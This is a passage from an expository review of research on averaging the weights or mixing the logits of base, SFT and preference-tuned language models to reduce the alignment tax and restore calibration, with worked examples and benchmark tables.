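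Liu and colleagues also used mixing to choose a penalty for a new training run. They tried values of α from 0 to 2 on Zephyr-7B and scored the mixtures on MT-Bench, a set of 160 conversational questions with GPT-4 as judge. The score was about highest at α = 1 but still close to its peak at 0.5, so they retrained the model with twice the penalty:

| Zephyr-7B | SFT checkpoint | Retrained, β = 0.2 | Original tuned model, β = 0.1 |
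|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 36.47 | 30.02 | 12.74 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 43.58 | 54.72 | 57.45 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 61.42 | 61.79 | 61.07 |
| Average of six tests, including these | 59.78 | 61.55 | 59.23 |

The retrained model recovered about 73% of the lost maths score and kept about 80% of the gain on TruthfulQA. It scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.37 for the original. A stronger penalty had worked less well for InstructGPT.

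As the last row of the table shows, the retrained model has the best average, even though it beats both other models on only one of the six tests, MMLU, and by less than half a point. An intermediate model can have a higher average than both of the models it lies between without any new ability, if it keeps most of one model's strength in maths and most of the other's in truthfulness.

### Putting the mixture into one model

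Mixing logits requires running two models, which doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) tried training a single model to reproduce the mixture's probabilities. They then developed an alternative that adds one new layer at the bottom of an SFT checkpoint and trains only that layer with DPO. The network processes each input with and without the new layer and mixes the resulting logits.

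Their results change fairly gradually as α rises from 0 to 1. On Arena-Hard, which measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers, their version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.6% at α = 0, 24.4% at α = 1, and 14.0%, exactly halfway, at α = 0.5. Qwen2.5-7B scored 8.3%, 30.5% and 45.1% as α rose, while its score on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, fell from 82.2% to 77.8% and then 72.7%. Moving back towards the SFT checkpoint would therefore recover some of Qwen's maths performance but would not help Llama's, which rose from 57.0% to 60.7% with tuning.

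In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model to match mixed logits. They report that the model then needed 54.63% fewer tokens with no loss of performance.

### From logits to weights

Averaging weights is a cheaper way to get a single model, but a network's logits are not a linear function of its weights. The two methods agree only approximately, and the reason is calculus. Let f(θ) be one logit for a fixed prompt. For a small weight difference Δ,

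f(θ_start + αΔ) ≈ f(θ_start) + α ∇f(θ_start) · Δ

where ∇f is the list of rates at which the logit changes with each weight. At α = 1 the same formula gives f(θ_tuned) ≈ f(θ_start) + ∇f(θ_start) · Δ. Substituting this into the first line gives

f(θ_start + αΔ) ≈ (1−α) f(θ_start) + α f(θ_tuned)

so averaging the weights approximates mixing the logits. *Low-loss connection of weight vectors* (2020) credits Izmailov and colleagues (2018) with showing this for networks whose weights lie close together. *Model soups* (2022) sets up the same comparison, between the logits of the averaged network and the averaged logits of the two originals.

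The approximation fails when tuning moves the weights too far, as a network with two weights shows. Suppose the network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, so an input of 1 gives an output of w₁w₂. If tuning moves the weights from (1, 1) to (3, 3), the output rises from 1 to 9. The mean of those outputs is 5, but the averaged weights, (2, 2), give 4. If tuning moves the weights only to (1.1, 1.1), the mean output is 1.105 and the averaged weights give 1.1025, which is almost the same.

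The general rule is that the averaged network's logit differs from the mixed logit by about

−½ α(1−α) ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the slopes themselves change. In the example, Δ was 20 times smaller the second time and the error 400 times smaller. The error also disappears at both ends and, if H stays roughly constant, is largest at α = 0.5. So the approximation is worst in the middle of the range, where people most often use it.

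How closely weight averaging matches logit averaging in real language models has to be tested. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) found that the accuracy of weight averages rose and fell with the accuracy of averaged logits, and attributed this to the activations averaging almost linearly. That is encouraging, but two models can have similar accuracy and still give quite different answers. In the most relevant comparison, Liu and colleagues averaged Zephyr-7B's weights and, separately, its logits, and scored both on MT-Bench. Averaging the weights worked, but less well than averaging the logits.

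### Why smooth mixing can change behaviour abruptly

The probabilities change nonlinearly even when the logits move in a straight line. Suppose a prompt asks for the result of a fair coin flip. The starting checkpoint outputs "heads" with probability 0.50, and the tuned model with probability 0.95. Their log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), are 0 and about 2.94. Averaging these gives log-odds of 1.47, or a probability of about 0.81. Picking one of the two models at random for each flip would instead produce "heads" 72.5% of the time, the average of the two probabilities.

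Mixing logits therefore restores less variety in this case than mixing probabilities. Lowering the probability of heads to 72.5% takes an α of about 0.33. But mixing logits can restore variety with less nonsense than raising the temperature. Suppose the starting checkpoint gives a nonsense token a probability of 0.001 and the tuned model gives it 0.0001, with heads and tails otherwise much as before. At temperature 2, the tuned model outputs "heads" about 81% of the time, like the equal mixture, but it outputs the nonsense token 0.8% of the time, compared with 0.04% for the mixture. Over an answer of 100 such tokens, the chance of at least one nonsense token would be about 56% with the higher temperature and 4% with the mixture.

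The curve matters more for behaviours that tuning reverses almost completely. Take a behaviour, such as refusing a certain request, whose log-odds go from −6 before tuning to +6 after it. If the logits mix linearly, the log-odds at α are 12α − 6:

| α | Log-odds | How often the behaviour occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 0.25 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 0.4 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 77% |
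| 0.75 | 3 | 95.3% |
| 1 | 6 | 99.8% |

More than half of the total change happens between α = 0.4 and 0.6. The switch can also happen away from the middle. If the log-odds ran from −10 to +2, it would happen at about α = 0.83. Different behaviours can therefore switch at different values of α, and in a coarse sweep one may seem to vanish between two neighbouring models.

Hu and colleagues measured an abrupt change of this kind on ToxiGen, a toxicity test on which higher scores are safer. Gemma-3-12B, averaged with its base model, scored 58.1 at α = 0.8, 58.2 at 0.9 and 86.4 at 1. Given the table, one wouldn't expect the score to hardly move and then jump 28 points in the last step. Many prompts could have switching points above 0.9, but it seems at least as likely that averaging the weights stops approximating mixed logits here, or that the averaged models mishandle something such as the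 chat format.

### What the penalty does not explain

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with a stronger KL penalty, using PPO on OpenLLaMA-3B. They trained models with KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and compared them with averages of a PPO-tuned model and its SFT checkpoint. The stronger penalties reduced forgetting somewhat, but the averages kept more of the earlier abilities for a given reward, so the two methods are not exactly equivalent.

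One likely reason is that PPO doesn't find the optimum that the derivation assumes. Lin and colleagues describe training as unstable, and in more than 20 runs they found that models with penalties below 0.05 collapsed before reaching the highest possible reward. Each new training run also has its own random errors, whereas averaging scales down the errors of a finished run. *Rewarded soups* (2023) similarly reports that averages of models trained on different rewards sometimes outperformed models trained directly on the combined reward. It speculates that averaging reduces variance and acts as regularisation.

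Hu's averages beat both original models on MMLU-Pro, which is more than a better trade-off between them. Mixing logits can do this when the two models make different mistakes. Suppose the right answer is A, the starting checkpoint gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the tuned model gives them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Both models pick a wrong answer, but an equal mixture of their logits picks A, with a probability of about 0.47, because A is the only answer to which both models give a substantial probability.

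### Complementary features

Lin and colleagues use this idea to explain why averaging works. They study a classifier, much simpler than a transformer, that takes in many weak features of each input. Each feature points to the right class with probability 1−p and otherwise to a class picked at random. Each model uses n of the features and adds up their votes. One model might recognise a dog by its shape and another by the texture of its coat. When two models solve similar tasks with different features, the average can use both sets, which are less likely to fail together. When the tasks have no classes in common, averaging neither helps nor hurts.

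The proof assumes that all features are equally strong, that they fail independently, that they are orthogonal (so one feature's vote never leaks into another's) and that there is little noise. For two models with m features in common, working on the same task, Lin and colleagues give these accuracies:

single model: F( (1−p)√n )

average: F( (1−p)√2 · n/√(n+m) )

F is an increasing function. The averaged model is as accurate as a single model with twice as many features if the two models share no features, and averaging gives no accuracy gain if they share all of them.

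There is a problem with the second formula, however: it fits averaging the models' outputs, not their weights. In an average of outputs, a shared feature gets two votes and an unshared one gets one. Lin and colleagues define weight averaging as averaging the feature switches and the classifier separately and then multiplying the results. A shared feature has double strength in both, so it gets four votes. Accuracy depends on the sum of the votes divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, and for two models with 20 features each this gives:

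| Shared features | Averaging outputs (Lin's formula) | Averaging weights (Lin's definition) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 26.7 | 20 |
| 15 | 22.9 | 19.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |

Each entry is the number of features a single model would need to be equally accurate. Weight averaging gives no gain once half of the features are shared, and beyond that the average is slightly worse than either model. A tuned model presumably inherits most of its features from its starting checkpoint, so the relevant entries are those where at least half of the features are shared. The simplified model therefore gives decent support for mixing logits but only weak support for averaging the weights of two closely related models.

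The experimental evidence is more favourable. Lin and colleagues reasoned that different tasks share low-level features, such as representations of words, so averaging the lower layers should help most. They divided OpenLLaMA-3B's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, leaving the others as tuned. Averaging layers 1–8 improved both the reward and the scores on abilities the model had before tuning. Models tuned with DPO and PPO showed the same pattern.

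This confirms the prediction about layers, but not the premise that the two models use different features, which the experiment did not measure. The same result could also occur if preference training had changed the lower layers in ways that helped with neither task, and averaging shrank those changes. Wortsman and colleagues did find that CLIP models made different mistakes before and after fine-tuning. Repeating that comparison on the questions where a language-model average beats both originals would test the premise more directly.

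### Moving to a flatter region

Hu and colleagues offer a geometric interpretation instead. They suggest that instruction tuning drives a model into a sharp, overconfident minimum, where a small change to the weights in almost any direction makes the loss much worse. They also suggest that averaging moves the model back towards the base model's broad basin, a flatter region where small changes affect the loss less. Earlier work has linked flatter regions with better calibration and generalisation. Hu and colleagues also compare weight averaging with Bayesian model averaging, which combines the predictions of many plausible sets of weights. They say they have no formal theory of why averaged models outperform both originals.

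Their evidence for a sharp minimum is indirect. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, average confidence rose from about 40% in the base models to over 90% in the tuned ones. But they do not report measuring sharpness, which is how the loss responds to changes in the weights. Confidence describes only a model's outputs, and networks with identical outputs can differ in sharpness. In the two-weight network, for example, weights of (1, 4) and (2, 2) both give an output of 4. If the target output is 4 and the loss is the squared error, the total curvature is 34 at the first point and 16 at the second.

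The explanation "from a sharp minimum to a flat one" also doesn't describe a path through a single loss landscape. The base model lies near a minimum of the pre-training loss and the tuned model near a minimum of the loss used for tuning, but neither is necessarily near a minimum of the other's loss. Comparing sharpness would require using one fixed set of examples, adding random noise of the same size to the weights at each α, and measuring how much the loss rises.

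Better calibration doesn't favour this explanation over others, because mixing logits also lowers confidence wherever the starting checkpoint is less sure. Comparing averaged weights with mixed logits at the same α would be a better test. Mixed logits should show the benefit too if it comes from combining different mistakes, but not if it comes from a flatter region of weight space. Liu and colleagues found that mixed logits did better on Zephyr-7B, which gives no sign that averaging the weights adds a benefit. However, the MT-Bench score was about highest at the tuned model itself, so there was hardly any gain to explain. The same comparison would be more informative on Gemma-3-12B's MMLU-Pro scores, where the midpoint beats both the starting checkpoint and the tuned model.

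## Testing whether lost abilities return

The layer experiment on OpenLLaMA-3B was part of a larger study in which Lin and colleagues compared averaging with most of the known methods for reducing forgetting. The study was the first systematic test of whether averaging restores abilities that preference training has weakened.

### The OpenLLaMA experiment

The researchers chose OpenLLaMA-3B because it takes little compute to train and its pre-training data are public. After fine-tuning it on ShareGPT, they ran ten rounds of rejection sampling on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, they sampled 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts.

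Three groups of tests measured the alignment tax. The "common sense" group used multiple-choice questions from ARC, PIQA and RACE (a set of English exams). The second group tested reading comprehension with SQuAD and DROP, scored by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. The third tested French-to-English translation, scored by BLEU, which measures how many short phrases a translation shares with a human one.

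As the reward rose, reading and translation scores kept falling, while common-sense scores improved at first and then declined. Lin and colleagues give the OpenLLaMA results only as plots, but the axis ranges show that the effects differed greatly in size. The translation plot runs from 5 to 30 BLEU and the reading plot from 11 to 18 F1, while the common-sense plot covers only 53.8% to 55.2%. Averaging could therefore restore a lot of translation ability, but could raise the common-sense score by hardly more than a percentage point.

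BLEU can fall even when the model's French is intact, because a chat model may introduce its translation with a friendly sentence, and then a smaller share of its output matches the reference. The experiment does not separate lost knowledge from a change in response style, and averaging could help with either.

This work averaged the RLHF-tuned model with the SFT model it started from, so the results don't show whether averaging can undo losses from SFT. Later papers sometimes describe it as averaging a tuned model with its pre-trained base, perhaps because the abstract refers to the forgetting of "pretrained abilities".

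### Averaging against the alternatives

A model that has barely changed has also barely forgotten anything, so comparing abilities alone would be unfair. Lin and colleagues plotted each ability against the reward and asked which method kept the most ability at a given reward. They tried each method at several strengths:

| Method | How it limits forgetting | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Keeps the model from an earlier round | Rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 |
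| Weight penalties (L1 and L2) | Punish distance from the SFT checkpoint's weights | Five strengths each |
| LoRA | Restricts training to a low-rank update | Ranks from 16 to 512 |
| Distillation | Punishes differences from the SFT checkpoint's outputs | Three strengths |
| KL penalty (with PPO) | Lowers the reward as output probabilities move away from the SFT checkpoint's | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Replay | Mixes pre-training text into RLHF | 0.25 to 4 times as much text as the RLHF data |
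| Averaging | Mixes the finished model with the SFT checkpoint | α from 0 to 1 |

All the methods that need no pre-training data reduced forgetting but gave up some reward. Averaging offered a better trade-off than nearly all the others. The evidence for its advantage over the KL penalty comes from a plot that covers only reading comprehension.

The design probably favoured averaging somewhat. Following earlier work, the team first ran ordinary rejection sampling, saved the best answers along the way, and then trained each model with added restrictions on that collection, starting again from the SFT checkpoint. The restricted models therefore didn't learn from their own answers, and a penalised model that had done so might have found a better compromise. Averaging is also much easier to tune, because trying another α takes no training, whereas every new penalty strength needs another run.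 This is a practical advantage, but it also means that the competing methods were tried at only a few settings.

Replay, the idea behind InstructGPT's PPO-ptx, was the only alternative that clearly beat averaging on a benchmark, which was reading comprehension. It did worse than averaging on common sense and translation, which is surprising because replay, unlike averaging, had access to pre-training text.

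Lin and colleagues suggest that the replayed sample was too small to cover every ability. The RLHF data had 400 million tokens and the pre-training data had 1.2 trillion, so replaying four times the RLHF data covers about 0.13% of the pre-training text. The paper gives 0.03%, which leaves out the factor of four. The explanation is plausible for translation, since a small random sample may well contain little French, but they did not test it by replaying text chosen for a particular ability. Someone who has the original data and cares mostly about reading comprehension still has a reason to prefer replay.

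### A different ratio for each block of layers

Averaging only the lowest third of the layers had improved both the reward and the earlier abilities, so a single α for the whole network seemed wasteful. Heterogeneous Model Averaging (HMA) gives each block of layers its own ratio. In one illustration, the tuned model's share is 0.3 in the lowest block, 0.5 in the middle and 0.7 at the top, for a mean of 0.5. The algorithm finds the ratios as follows:

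1. Run RLHF as usual and choose an overall α.
2. Let the tuned model answer prompts from the RLHF data. Take the 5,000 answers with the highest rewards and sample about 2,000 of them.
3. Divide the layers into K blocks, usually three, and give block k the ratio α_k. The mean of the ratios must equal α.
4. Keep both models' weights fixed and adjust only the K ratios, so that the averaged model gives the saved answers as high a probability as possible.
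5. Average each block with its final ratio.

Step 4 aims for a high reward. Maximising the reward directly would take another round of reinforcement learning, so the algorithm takes a shortcut and imitates answers already known to score well.

To keep the mean fixed, the algorithm adjusts unrestricted numbers s_k and converts them to ratios:

α_k = Kα · (σ(s_k) + ε) / Σ_j (σ(s_j) + ε)

A larger ε keeps the ratios closer together. With three blocks and ε = 1, each ratio lies between 0.6α and 1.5α. The paper's formula omits the factor K, so its ratios add up to α instead of averaging α.

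HMA assumes that two models with the same mean ratio have forgotten about the same amount. The procedure doesn't measure forgetting, and the earlier experiment gives reason to doubt the assumption, since different layers gave very different trade-offs. Lin and colleagues saw the problem when they increased the number of blocks from three to six and nine. At the same mean ratio, the reward went up and reading comprehension went down. The overall trade-off was slightly worse than with three blocks but still better than with a single α.

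HMA has the advantage of needing no examples of the abilities it is meant to protect. AdaMerging, an existing method that tunes a separate ratio for each layer, needs data from the relevant tasks. When the team gave AdaMerging labelled reading-comprehension examples, it did poorly at preserving common sense.

HMA also improved on uniform averaging for models tuned with DPO and PPO. For a test on larger models, the team used two versions of Zephyr, one built on Mistral-7B and the other on Gemma-7B. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as judge:

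| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β | Zephyr-7B-β with HMA | Zephyr-7B-Gemma | Zephyr-7B-Gemma with HMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 8.10% | 9.32% | 11.3% | 11.5% |
| Reading (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
| Common sense | 66.34% | 66.55% | 66.3% | 66.4% |
| Translation (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

Every score rose, but the gains outside reading are small. The table omits the SFT checkpoints, so readers can't tell how much the models had lost or what share of the loss they recovered. It also omits ordinary averaging. The evidence that HMA improves on a uniform ratio comes from plots, including one for Zephyr-7B-β that uses a separate preference model, PairRM, instead of GPT-4.

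The HMA result for Zephyr-7B-β used α = 0.2, the setting Lin and colleagues recommend in general. This 0.2 is probably the SFT checkpoint's share of the average, which would make the recommendation α = 0.8 under their formula, where α is the tuned model's share. Read literally, the formula would keep only a fifth of what RLHF changed at α = 0.2. But in their plots, settings from 0.1 to 0.6 gave OpenLLaMA rewards of about 6 to 7, the upper half of the range in the full comparison, whereas a model with a tenth of the RLHF changes should be near the bottom.

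### Pulling the model back between rounds of training

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, made averaging part of the training procedure. They trained Google's Gemma 7B with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, beginning from an SFT checkpoint. Each round of WARP has three steps:

1. **Train with a moving anchor.** The KL penalty normally measures distance from the SFT checkpoint. WARP measures it from a running average of the model's own weights, which moves 1% of the way towards the current model at every training step. After 100 steps, the checkpoint from which training began makes up only about 37% of the anchor, so the penalty loosens as training goes on.
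2. **Merge separate runs.** The team trained two models from the same checkpoint, showing them the prompts in different orders, and merged the two weight differences with SLERP.
3. **Interpolate towards the initialisation.** They averaged the merged model with the checkpoint from which the round began, usually with α = 0.3. The result is the starting point for the next round.

SLERP matters more when merging two trained models than when averaging a tuned model with its starting checkpoint. The full weights of the two trained models point in nearly the same direction, but their changes from the starting checkpoint are almost at right angles. If two changes are equally long and at right angles, their linear midpoint is 71% as long as either, so linear merging also pulls the model back towards the start, whereas SLERP keeps the full length. As expected, SLERP produced higher rewards than linear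 merging, at a slightly higher KL divergence from the SFT checkpoint.

The third step is ordinary weight averaging. Ramé and colleagues tested it on models merged after different amounts of training, varying α between 0 and 1 and plotting reward against KL divergence. As α fell, KL divergence fell proportionally more than reward.

For small changes, averaging should keep a larger share of the reward gain than of the KL divergence. The KL divergence is zero at the starting checkpoint and can't be negative, so it initially grows with the square of the distance from that checkpoint, while the reward grows roughly in proportion to the distance. If both rules held all the way to the tuned model, α = 0.3 would keep 30% of the reward gain and only 9% of the KL divergence.

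For Gemma, averaging also worked better than stopping the training early, which is another way to keep a model close to the start. The plots show that, at the same KL divergence, the averages had higher rewards than the models saved during the two training runs. Longer training helped even at low KL divergence, provided that a smaller α then moved the model part of the way back.

Some of this advantage comes from the second step, merging. At α = 1 there is no interpolation, so any lead the merged model has there comes from merging, and merging up to five runs improved the results further. The third step, interpolation, produces a range of models with progressively lower KL divergence and a fairly small loss of reward. Interpolating from a single run would test that step more cleanly.

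The experiment also measures forgetting only indirectly, through KL divergence from the SFT checkpoint, which shows how far the output probabilities have moved but not which abilities have disappeared. Ramé and colleagues report benchmarks after three rounds of the whole procedure. The model scored 66.8% on GSM8K, compared with 55.6% for Google's Gemma 7B 1.1 release, and 57.6% on MMLU, compared with 56.4%. But Gemma 1.1 was tuned separately, so its lower GSM8K score doesn't show that WARP recovered anything the SFT checkpoint could do.

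Repeating the procedure helped at first. In comparisons with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral AI, a score of 0.5 meant "slightly better" and 1 meant "better". A single run with the moving anchor scored 0.07, one round of WARP 0.13 and three rounds 0.18. Two more rounds brought no further improvement. Averaging was attractive because it took little compute, but each round of WARP requires at least two full training runs.

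### Averaging once or at every step

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), of Alibaba's Qwen team, report a less favourable result for one-off averaging in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*. They tuned three models with DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs of answers ranked by GPT-4. For the two sizes of Qwen1.5, they started from SFT models. For LLaMA-3-8B, they started from Meta's released Instruct model, which had already gone through preference training.

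They then compared plain DPO with two kinds of merging. One was a single linear average with the starting checkpoint after training, and the other was OnDARE, their best method for merging during training. The benchmark figures below average seven categories, including maths, coding, reading and knowledge:

| Model and measure | Starting checkpoint | DPO | DPO, averaged once | DPO with OnDARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
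| Qwen1.5-1.8B, benchmarks | 41.8 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, benchmarks | 57.3 | 58.4 | 58.2 | 59.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, benchmarks | 57.7 | 58.0 | 56.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 3.99 | 4.79 | 3.83 | 4.84 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 10.71 | 11.66 | 10.01 | 11.94 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 22.92 | 24.10 | 24.12 | 25.67 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that one-off merging reduces the alignment tax at the expense of human preference. The Qwen results fit the claim about preference, since averaging wiped out the whole AlpacaEval gain from DPO and left the models slightly below their SFT checkpoints. The reduction in alignment tax is harder to see in these numbers, because DPO did not lower the benchmark average of any of the three models.

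Losses did occur in individual categories. Of the 21 combinations of model and category, DPO lowered six:

| Model and category | Starting checkpoint | DPO | DPO, averaged once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B, agent tasks | 70.8 | 67.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B, reading | 52.2 | 50.8 | 50.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, coding | 23.0 | 22.1 | 24.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, code-switching | 75.0 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, coding | 39.5 | 39.3 | 39.1 |
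| LLaMA-3-8B, code-switching | 41.8 | 41.4 | 36.9 |

Code-switching here means unexpected changes of language within an answer, and higher scores are better. Averaging recovered most or all of the loss in two cases and about a quarter in a third. In the other three, it made the loss slightly or considerably larger. Several of the losses are small enough to be noise, but these results are much weaker than OpenLLaMA's.

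The size of the loss probably explains much of the disagreement. OpenLLaMA seems to have lost a lot of its translation ability, so moving back towards the SFT checkpoint could restore some of it. The Qwen models improved in most categories during DPO, and averaging partly undid those improvements, lowering Qwen1.5-7B's scores by 1.2 points in maths and 2.3 in instruction following. The size of the loss also depends on the test. DPO lowered Zephyr-7B's GSM8K score from 36 to 13, a far greater loss than any in Lu's table, but the Zephyr tests by Lin and colleagues did not include maths. It makes sense to check that a model has lost abilities before using averaging to recover them.

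All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Hu and colleagues tested some newer models, including Gemma-3, but averaged them with base models, so the accuracy gains they found do not replicate Lin's result.

OnDARE did better than one-off averaging on all six measures in the first table. It changes what happens at each training step. Where the standard optimiser would add an update u to the weights, OnDARE adds

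(1−w) · F(u) + w · F(θ_SFT − θ_base)

F sets a random selection of entries to zero, and w is a very small number. (Here θ_SFT stands for whichever checkpoint DPO began from.)

The second term points from the base model towards the SFT checkpoint. Since training begins at the SFT checkpoint, the term pushes the model further from the base and exaggerates what the model learned in SFT, whereas averaging with the SFT checkpoint at every step would move the model back towards that checkpoint. Lu and colleagues first tried merging all of the model's accumulated changes with those from SFT at each step, but training was unstable, so they merged only the newest update.

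The push is also tiny. On the smallest Qwen model, w = 5 × 10⁻⁷ gave the best benchmark average, so 1,000 steps would add at most 0.05% of the difference between the base and SFT models. The random deletion of updates might therefore account for some of the gain. ChildTuning, which deletes updates without adding the second term, raised the benchmark average by 0.3 points on the smallest Qwen and 0.2 on LLaMA-3, compared with 0.5 and 1.3 for OnDARE. Deletion alone doesn't seem to explain the LLaMA-3 result, though it is hard to see how such a small push could.

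The benchmark gains are also uneven. On LLaMA-3, code-switching rose by 6.6 points and agent tasks by 3.0, while the changes in the other five categories summed to about zero. On the smallest Qwen, reading rose by 4.9 points, more than the net gain across all seven categories. With IPO, a variant of DPO, OnDARE lowered Qwen1.5-7B's benchmark average from 58.1 to 57.0.

Lu and colleagues tried merging only once every 5 to 200 steps. As merges became less frequent, scores on MT-Bench, which estimates how well people might like the answers, fell towards those of ordinary DPO. The benchmark average fell less, so frequent merging seems to matter more for raising preference scores than for keeping earlier abilities.

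## Testing whether calibration and variety return

Accuracy scores alone can't show whether averaging also restores calibration and variety. Hu and colleagues measured both directly in models made by averaging the weights of released chat models with those of their base models.

### Computing calibration error

On a multiple-choice question, a model's confidence is the probability it gives to its top-ranked option. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

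ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40% | 20 | 30% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 40–60% | 30 | 50% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 95% | 60% | 0.35 | 0.175 |

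The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.215. The model is overconfident in every bin, so the ECE equals its average confidence (68.5%) minus its accuracy (47%). If it were underconfident in some bins, those gaps would add to the ECE instead of cancelling the gaps from overconfidence.

A model can have a low ECE and still answer most questions wrong. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, and the base version of Gemma-3-1B scored 11.2% on it, barely better than guessing, with an ECE of only 0.07. A model that always gave equal probability to all ten options would be almost perfectly calibrated but would score only about 10%.

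### How much calibration the chat models lost

Gemma-3-12B's expected calibration error on MMLU-Pro is 0.024 for the base model and 0.533 for the tuned model. The tuned model answers 39.8% of the questions correctly, so its average confidence must be about 93%. On GPQA, tuning raised average confidence from about 40% to over 90%, while the 12B model's accuracy fell from 34.7% to 33.6%.

Hu and colleagues compared eight pairs of base and chat models on MMLU-Pro. Calibration worsened in every pair, but by very different amounts. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE roughly tripled, from 0.059 to 0.191, while Gemma-3-4B's rose from 0.024 to 0.642. Accuracy went up in some pairs and down in others. Since SFT and preference training both come between the base model and the released chat model, these comparisons can't show which of them caused the loss of calibration.

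### What averaging restores

The table gives the most accurate SLERP average of each model on MMLU-Pro:

| Model | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy | Best average | Gain over the better original | ECE, tuned | ECE, best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 44.3% (α = 0.4) | 1.9 | 0.533 | 0.219 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 51.9% (α = 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.478 | 0.219 |
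| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 29.4% (α = 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.152 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 37.8% (α = 0.9) | 5.1 | 0.469 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 45.8% (α = 0.7) | 2.3 | 0.451 | 0.192 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7% | 37.7% | 37.7% (α = 0.9) | 0 | 0.191 | 0.064 |

Hu and colleagues report accuracy gains of more than 4 points over the tuned model for the two larger Gemma models. The base model was already more accurate than the tuned one, and the gain over it is about half as large. That gain still seems real, because accuracy rises and falls smoothly with α instead of jumping at one setting.

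They also report that averaging helps more as models grow. This holds within the Gemma family, where the 4-billion-parameter model gained only 0.9 points with linear averaging. The pattern is less consistent for Qwen, where the 3-billion-parameter model gained more than twice as much as the 7-billion-parameter one. Llama gained nothing.

Calibration returns only in part. At α = 0.5, Gemma-3-12B gets 44% of the questions right with an average confidence of up to 71%, which is much better than the tuned model's 93% but still far too high. Its ECE rises fairly steadily up to α = 0.9, then jumps from 0.430 to 0.533 in the last step. Going halfway back to the base recovers about half of the lost calibration, so the averaged model improves on a simple compromise between the two originals mostly in accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B did better, with an ECE of 0.148 for its halfway model compared with 0.257 for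 the mean of its two originals.

For Llama, giving the base model a 10% share of the average removed about 96% of the increase in ECE without reducing accuracy on MMLU-Pro. But it also lowered the model's IFEval score by 34 points, so it may have changed how the model responds to prompts in general, not just its confidence.

These results don't depend on the choice of SLERP. At the same α, the linear averages on MMLU-Pro are never more than about a third of a point away in accuracy, or about 0.01 in ECE:

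| Gemma-3-12B | Accuracy, SLERP | Accuracy, linear | ECE, SLERP | ECE, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2 | 43.94% | 43.97% | 0.125 | 0.126 |
| α = 0.4 | 44.25% | 44.17% | 0.219 | 0.221 |
| α = 0.6 | 43.76% | 43.82% | 0.311 | 0.312 |
| α = 0.8 | 42.13% | 42.15% | 0.395 | 0.395 |

Hu and colleagues don't report linear merging results for Llama, but DARE-TIES, a method that drops some of the weight changes before merging, produced a similar pattern on that model.

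Score gains from averaging depend heavily on the benchmark. On GPQA, the best SLERP average of Gemma-3-12B beats the base model by 1.1 points. Scores on that test move in steps of about 0.08 points, which implies roughly 1,200 questions and a standard error of about 1.4 points. The gain could therefore easily be noise. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, none of the Gemma-3-12B averages beat the tuned model, although the Qwen averages gained up to 1.8 points.

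On the hardest MATH problems, where a model has to produce the answer itself, no SLERP average beat its tuned model. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy dropped from 49.0% to 35.8% at α = 0.9. The gains in accuracy come from multiple-choice tests, so averaging is unlikely to help someone who mainly wants written solutions to maths problems.

### Temperature as an alternative

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T, chosen on labelled questions so that confidence matches accuracy. If a model gives three options 90%, 8% and 2%, T = 2 changes these to 69%, 21% and 10%. Accuracy stays the same because the ranking of the options doesn't change.

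Hu and colleagues argue that averaging does more, because it can change which option the model ranks first, and so its accuracy, needs no labelled questions for each task, and can improve open-ended writing. The MMLU-Pro results show that the claim about accuracy is right. The claim about labels is weaker, because the most accurate averages range from α = 0.4 to 0.9, and finding the best α also takes labelled questions.

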